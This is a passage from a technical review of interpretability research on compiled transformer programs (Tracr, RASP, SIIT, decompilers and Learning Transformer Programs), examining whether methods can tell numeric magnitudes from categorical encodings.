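Khan and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test for encoding either. It labels each of 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. In frac_prevs, for example, the first MLP is an "indicator" and the head is an "aggregator". The role would be the same whether an answer called is_x a category or a number. The best agent chose the right role 79% of the time.

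### Several circuits through one MLP

InterpBench left out sparse autoencoders because each of its models performs only one task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained models that each perform several. They wrote programs by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing adjacent duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. A token at the start of each input indicates the task. They gave the circuits separate attention heads but shared MLPs, hoping that single neurons would come to serve unrelated tasks, as they often do in language models.

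Anders and Garriga-Alonso didn't have time to check whether the neurons do this, or to train sparse autoencoders on the models. They also expected that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected variables, the result would be hard to interpret, because either the autoencoder could be at fault or SIIT might not have produced the variables in the expected form.

These models don't fill the gap in numerical tasks, because Anders and Garriga-Alonso used only categorical outputs to stay close to language models. The bracket-balancing program does compute a number as an intermediate step, the count of brackets open so far. The retrained model could store that count in any form its later components can use.

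They also reviewed the InterpBench programs public at the time and concluded that some don't work as intended and others amount to memorisation. They listed frac_prevs and pair_balance among the five most robust. These two programs, which fare worst under ablation, are therefore among the more meaningful ones, and better training for them would be worth the effort.

### Training the encoding as well

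One way to keep the encoding from changing is to supervise the stored values. Shaw and colleagues tried something similar with ALTA, the compiler whose programs can contain loops. Besides training networks on inputs and outputs, they trained on execution traces, which record the values of the program's variables at intermediate steps. ALTA stores a number along one dimension, so a network trained to reproduce those activations has to store it as a magnitude. The drawback is that the network can't learn its own encoding, as a realistic test model should.

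As a middle way, Gupta and colleagues suggest applying SIIT to subspaces instead of whole heads and MLPs. In related work, *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models* (2026) divides a speech model's embedding into one subspace per variable. Within each subspace, training pulls together examples with the same value and pushes apart examples with different values. Training also penalizes similarity between subspaces.

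This would give a number its own place, but the loss only distinguishes equal values from unequal ones. It doesn't treat 3 as closer to 4 than to 0, so it doesn't push the network to arrange the values in order along a line.

SIIT could be extended to make the network store a number as a magnitude. Training would patch only one chosen direction of the MLP's output, using values that include some between those that occur naturally. The Tracr model already gives the correct output for such patches, as the graded edits of is_x showed. A network that matched the Tracr model's outputs for many intermediate values would treat position along that direction as a quantity, although it could still scale or shift the numbers.

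### Compiled algorithms inside language models

The retrained models are tiny and do nothing except their task. Vergara-Browne and Soto used a pretrained model, GPT-2-large, and matched its residual stream to a compiled one through a linear map. Their training combines three losses, which reward correct answers, a close match between the two streams, and predictions on ordinary web text that stay close to the original model's. During training, they also replaced everything outside the mapped subspace at the last matched layer with activations from another example, which pushes the model to take its answer from the subspace.

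On held-out examples, the model reached 99.9% on bracket checking, 99.2% on counting the letter "x" and 95.0% on adding numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning did equally well or slightly better. Adding noise to the subspace that encodes the answer hurt the bracket task more than adding noise to random directions, so the model uses that subspace. However, the noise was added after the model had computed the answer, so this test gives little evidence about whether the model follows the program's intermediate steps.

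Inputs unlike the training data are more revealing:

| Test | Injected program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, last one missing | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times longer | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Counting, only "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, "y" replaced by "z" | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Addition with repeated carrying | 47.8% | 49.1% |

The compiled counting program would get the "z" inputs right, because it ignores every letter except "x". GPT-2's accuracy on them is 4.6%, so it isn't running that program on these inputs, even though its stream matched the program's during training. Vergara-Browne and Soto don't know why the bracket results are much better.

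Their matching loss is also poorly suited to magnitudes. It uses cosine similarity, which changes little when one magnitude among many one-hot codes is wrong, so training does little to make the network reproduce a count stored as 1/(1 + *w*).

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculated weights for arithmetic circuits and added them to two working language models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuits use extra dimensions added to the residual stream, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and the original weights keep operating on the original dimensions.

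Unlike Tracr's models, both normalise the stream before each component reads it, and the factor by which this rescales a stored number can vary more than 250-fold. Sah therefore stores a fixed reference value *r* next to each number *v* and reads their ratio, which the factor doesn't affect. An MLP does the division, using the identity

*(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr)(−eᵘv) du = v/r*

where SiLU(*z*) is *z* divided by 1 + *e*⁻ᶻ, the nonlinear function in these models' MLPs. The network approximates the integral with a few dozen neurons, each of which applies a different scale *eᵘ*. If normalisation multiplies both *r* and *v* by the same factor, the contributions shift from some neurons to others, but their sum stays almost the same.

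The ratio was essential. With the full construction, Granite solved 96.7% of arithmetic problems with numbers of up to six digits and Qwen solved 99.7%. When Sah used neurons of a single scale instead, accuracy fell to 8.3% for Granite and 20.0% for Qwen. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave 42.2% and 61.7%. The added circuits left other abilities intact, with Granite's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems going from 73.2% to 74.2%.

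Closely spaced values cause problems here, as they do in Tracr. The circuits store intermediate results as magnitudes of up to 81. They compare these magnitudes with thresholds halfway between whole numbers to determine whether to carry a digit, so an error of 0.5 can change the answer. In the 16-bit format that language models commonly use, Sah's worst-case bound on the rounding error exceeds 0.5 for values above 28. With 32-bit numbers, the bound stays below 0.15 for every value up to 81. When only the added circuits ran in 32 bits, Granite's circuit produced the right digits on 100% of problems, up from 99.2%.

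Sah aimed for exact arithmetic, but the result is also a language model that contains magnitudes with known positions and meanings. An interpretability method could find them too easily, because each has its own coordinate and the circuits occupy separate dimensions. Rotating the stream hides the variables of a Tracr model without changing its outputs. But when Sah rotated the coordinates, arithmetic accuracy dropped to zero and the models could no longer predict ordinary text, because their normalisation scales each coordinate by its own weight.

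## Recovering the program from the weights

A circuit-finding method can score perfectly on frac_prevs without identifying what the model counts. Decompiling is harder because recovering a program from a network's weights requires identifying every variable and the operation that produces it.

### A network that translates weights into RASP

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on Tracr's output. Tracr compiles most short programs in less than a second, so they could generate random programs, compile them and use the results as training data. Their generator starts with *tokens* and *indices*, then repeatedly picks a RASP operation and fills its inputs with existing variables. After they discarded programs that were too long, failed to compile or took too much time, about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights remained. Each program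 has 5 to 12 lines.

The decompiler is itself a transformer, modelled on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. Its encoder takes weight matrices instead of sound. Each matrix becomes one input token, made of all its entries flattened into a single list, plus a short label for its shape, layer, head and role. The decoder writes the program one symbol at a time. Each line has four symbols, which encode the operation and up to three inputs.

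The results on 1,000 new programs depended on what the decoder received while it was writing:

| Decompiled program | Decoder receives the correct program so far | Decoder receives its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same behaviour as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's two headline figures, over 30% identical and over 70% equivalent, come from different columns. The second column matters more because anyone who needs a decompiler doesn't have the correct program. The first column's low equivalence may be partly an artefact of giving the decoder the correct earlier lines. Suppose lines A and B can come in either order, and the decoder writes A first where the original has B. It then receives B as the correct first line and writes A next, so its output contains A twice and omits B.

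Part of the gap between 26% and 73% comes from information that no decompiler could recover. In one example, the original program takes the absolute value of a count, while the decompiled one replaces negative values with zero. Counts are never negative, so the two functions give the same results. Tracr compiles such a function as a table over the possible counts, so both versions should produce the same weights. Other equivalent programs might use a different algorithm. The scores don't distinguish these two cases, but recompiling each decompiled program and comparing its weights with the original weights would.

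Many test programs probably compute the same functions as programs seen in training. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% behaved the same as at least one other program, although only about 5% had the same code as another.

The data probably didn't include anything like frac_prevs. Thurnherr and Riesen rejected programs that average non-categorical values over more than one position because, they said, Tracr doesn't compile them correctly. Tracr can in fact average numbers that are 0 or 1 but not categories, which is nearly the reverse of the rule they gave. If the filter worked as described, it removed frac_prevs, which averages the number is_x. If Thurnherr and Riesen meant that they rejected averages of categories, frac_prevs would have needed a label marking is_x as a number, and the four symbols per line seem to leave no room for one.

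The data still included counts, through selector_width, and the compiled models first store each count *w* as the magnitude 1/(1 + *w*). But Tracr builds every selector_width in the same way, so the decompiler can recognise the pattern without working out how the count is stored. The results are good evidence that the variables and the order of operations can be recovered from compiled weights, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a magnitude can be distinguished from a category.

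The decompiler also depends on Tracr's coordinates. Rotating the residual stream leaves the program unchanged but alters the entries of nearly every matrix, and the training data contained no rotated models. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that ordinary trained weights are dense, while Tracr's are mostly zero. Their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and each input token holds only 2,000 numbers, too few for a 45-by-45 matrix. They suggest trying compressed Tracr models next, which would at least have denser weights.

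### Networks built to be converted into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted training to networks that translate directly into code. As in Tracr, every variable has its own dimensions. Each attention head learns which variables to use as its query, key and value, along with a table that pairs each value of the query variable with a single value of the key variable. Each MLP acts as a lookup table.

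Because gradient descent can't make such all-or-nothing choices directly, training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until one option dominates. After training, a fixed procedure keeps the most likely option for each choice and writes the network out as a Python program.

Some heads handle numbers. The network starts with the number 1 at every position, and a numerical head computes

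*output at position i = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ vⱼ*

where *Sᵢⱼ* is 1 if position *j* matches the query at position *i* and 0 otherwise, and *vⱼ* is the number at position *j*. This is a sum, whereas Tracr's heads compute averages. To count three matching tokens, a Tracr head writes 1/4, which an MLP then converts to 3. The numerical head writes 3 directly. Counts of 9 and 10 are therefore 1 apart instead of 0.0091, and a head with no matches simply returns 0, without a "bos" token to absorb its attention.

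The disadvantage is that this isn't a standard attention head. The numbers must also be whole numbers within a known range, because the conversion to code lists every value an MLP might receive. A fraction such as 1/3 could be represented only as a category.

Friedman and colleagues trained these networks on seven tasks from the original RASP paper, with at most 8 tokens per input, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. Five networks got more than 99% of output tokens right. The weakest, which lists tokens in order of frequency, got 75.7%.

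Without numerical heads and MLPs, accuracy at counting how often each token occurs fell from 100% to 83%. On a harder version, which asks how many different tokens share the same count, it fell from 98% to 53%. But accuracy on both bracket tasks stayed at about 99%, even though the obvious solution is to keep a running count of open brackets. So a network can do well on a task that seems to need counting without storing a count as a number.

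The extracted code can be hard to understand. One sorting program has about 300 lines and relies on rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. The networks also performed worse than standard transformers on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

### Correct counts and wrong answers

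In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained such networks and scored complete answers as well as individual tokens. Their frequency-ranking program got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of whole answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

One program extracted from a trained network counts how often each token occurs, and it got every test answer right. A formal verifier then found that it fails on an input of seven copies of "4". In the code, an attention head correctly counts seven, but the final classifier has no label for 7 because no training example had that answer, so the program outputs 6. A second network with the same settings failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000, which a random test set could easily miss. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with large counts, five new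 networks answered every possible input correctly.

An error in frequency ranking shows more about how these programs use a magnitude. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the correct answer is 4 3 1, but the program returns 4 4 1. One head correctly writes the number 4, since "4" occurs four times. The classifier multiplies this count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds the result to that answer's score. For the second place in the ranking, the scores are:

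| Contribution | Answer "3" | Answer "4" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of "4" | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

Without the count, "3" would have narrowly won. The weights in the extracted program make this mistake visible. A probe would have read the count correctly, and patching could have shown that the count affects the output, but neither result would establish that the program uses the count sensibly.

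Replacing mixed choices with all-or-nothing ones can also break a solution. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

### Translating ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* applies a different method to transformers trained in the usual way. Since every component adds to the residual stream, the method can split an activation by the path each part took, such as "token code, then head 2, then head 5". Each path becomes a variable in a dialect of RASP called D-RASP. A variable that started as a token code has one entry per word in the vocabulary, however many dimensions the network has.

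Attention scores become readable in the same way. If *E* holds the token embeddings, *P* the position embeddings, and *Q* and *K* are a first-layer head's query and key matrices, then the matrix

*EᵀQᵀKP*

gives the score between each token as a query and each position as a key. The full translation is exact if linear functions can replace the layer normalisations.

The product also doesn't depend on the network's coordinates. Rotating the stream by a matrix *R* changes *E* to *RE*, *P* to *RP*, *Q* to *QRᵀ* and *K* to *KRᵀ*, but the product stays the same because *RᵀR* is the identity matrix. The rotation that would disrupt Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler therefore doesn't change the product.

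The exact program is too long to read because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For a network with four layers of four heads, it has 16,201,616 lines. The method therefore trains masks to remove as many lines as possible, replacing their contributions with learned constants. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple ready-made operations, such as "key equals query". The result counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the network's predictions at every position scored in training.

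The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The algorithmic tasks included sorting, copying and finding the most frequent token. For the formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, the network had to give every symbol that could come next.

| Type of task | Tasks | Network works on long inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
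| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

These rates are for the network that did best on long inputs in each task, so they describe favourable cases. Decompilation failed for all six tasks whose best network broke down on long inputs. The researchers argue that such networks probably don't contain a short program to recover.

That is plausible, but there are exceptions in both directions. The network for brackets nested at most three deep was 100% accurate on long inputs, but the method couldn't replace its layer normalisation. In a separate test with ten random seeds per task, the method decompiled at least three networks that didn't exceed 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple algorithm.

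### Fractions in the recovered programs

The program for finding the most frequent token has three lines. It attends equally to all positions, averages their one-hot token codes, and outputs the token with the largest entry. The method found this program in a one-layer and a four-layer network, and in all ten one-layer networks trained from different random seeds.

Tracr doesn't allow heads to average one-hot codes, but each entry of such an average is a correct magnitude. On "bos x a c x", a head that averages the codes writes 2/5 for "x" and 1/5 each for "bos", "a" and "c". The entry for "x" is what frac_prevs computes, except that the average also counts "bos" as a token. So one head can calculate the fraction for every token at once, without an MLP to compute is_x first.

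The translation also shows how the original network encodes the fractions. In its stream, the fraction for "x" lies along the direction obtained by multiplying the embedding of "x" by the head's value matrix. These directions need not be perpendicular, so fractions for different tokens may overlap.

The program for brackets nested at most four deep uses the same average. If *f* is the fraction of positions holding each symbol, the number of open brackets is

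*(f_open − f_close)/f_bos*

because "bos" occurs exactly once. The network can avoid the division by comparing the fractions directly. Another opening bracket can follow if *f_open − f_close* is less than 4*f_bos*, a closing bracket can follow if *f_open* is greater than *f_close*, and the string can end if the two are equal. After "bos (", for example, the fractions are 1/4 for "bos", 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The difference equals *f_bos*, so one bracket is open.

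After *n* brackets, *f_bos* is 1/(1 + *n*), the same kind of number that Tracr's selector_width writes. This value shrinks as the string grows, so after 150 brackets one level of nesting changes the difference by only 0.0066. The network still correctly handled 98.3% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. Trained networks can therefore use closely spaced magnitudes, at least when an MLP only has to compare them with a few thresholds.

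Other recovered programs rely more on categories. In the sorting program, a head gives the most weight to the smallest number above the current one, and an MLP then turns the mixture into something close to a one-hot code. In a task of counting up from one number to another, a matrix maps each number's one-hot code to the next number, so the network doesn't need a magnitude to count.

Some of this interpretation still takes human work. Ready-made operations replaced 34% of the attention-score operations, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the MLPs. For the rest, a person has to examine matrices or sample inputs and outputs. The results also can't be compared with an original program, because the networks learned their tasks from data. Rotated Tracr models would provide one, and they meet the condition on layer normalisation because they have none.

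### Comparing networks without recovering a program

Sun and Toneva ask a narrower question, whether two networks run the same algorithm, and answer it without identifying the algorithm. They tested their method on their permutation checkers, the 100 SIIT-trained variants of each of six compiled programs.

Their measure, congruity, repeatedly takes two variants of one network and one variant of the other. It checks whether the first variant is closer to its sibling than to the outsider, where closeness means that linear functions can convert each network's activations into the other's. If both networks run the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer about half the time. If they run different algorithms, it should almost always be closer. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the shares of checks in which the sibling is closer, using each network in turn as the starting point, congruity is

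*1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|*

This is 1 when both shares are one half and 0 when both are 1.

Variants of the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list, and 0.01 between them and the two that look for duplicates by counting. On the task of naming the person who receives something, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

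Sun and Toneva say their compiled programs use only categorical variables and heads that either select a position or ignore it. This restriction excludes programs like frac_prevs, which outputs a graded number. It also leaves open what happens when two networks run the same algorithm but one stores a variable as a category and the other as a magnitude.

Linear similarity could make such networks look different. A linear function can turn a one-hot code for 0 to 4 into the number exactly, but no linear function can turn the number back into the code. We calculate that if the five values are equally common, the best linear function of the number explains only 25% of the variance in the one-hot code. If every variant of one network used one-hot codes and every variant of the other used magnitudes, siblings would tend to be closer, and congruity would fall even though both networks ran the same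 algorithm. Other variables that the networks store in the same way would weaken this effect.

SIIT doesn't control how a network encodes a variable, so compiling the same program with both encodings and retraining each version with SIIT wouldn't be a proper test. The test would need networks whose training also fixes the encoding.
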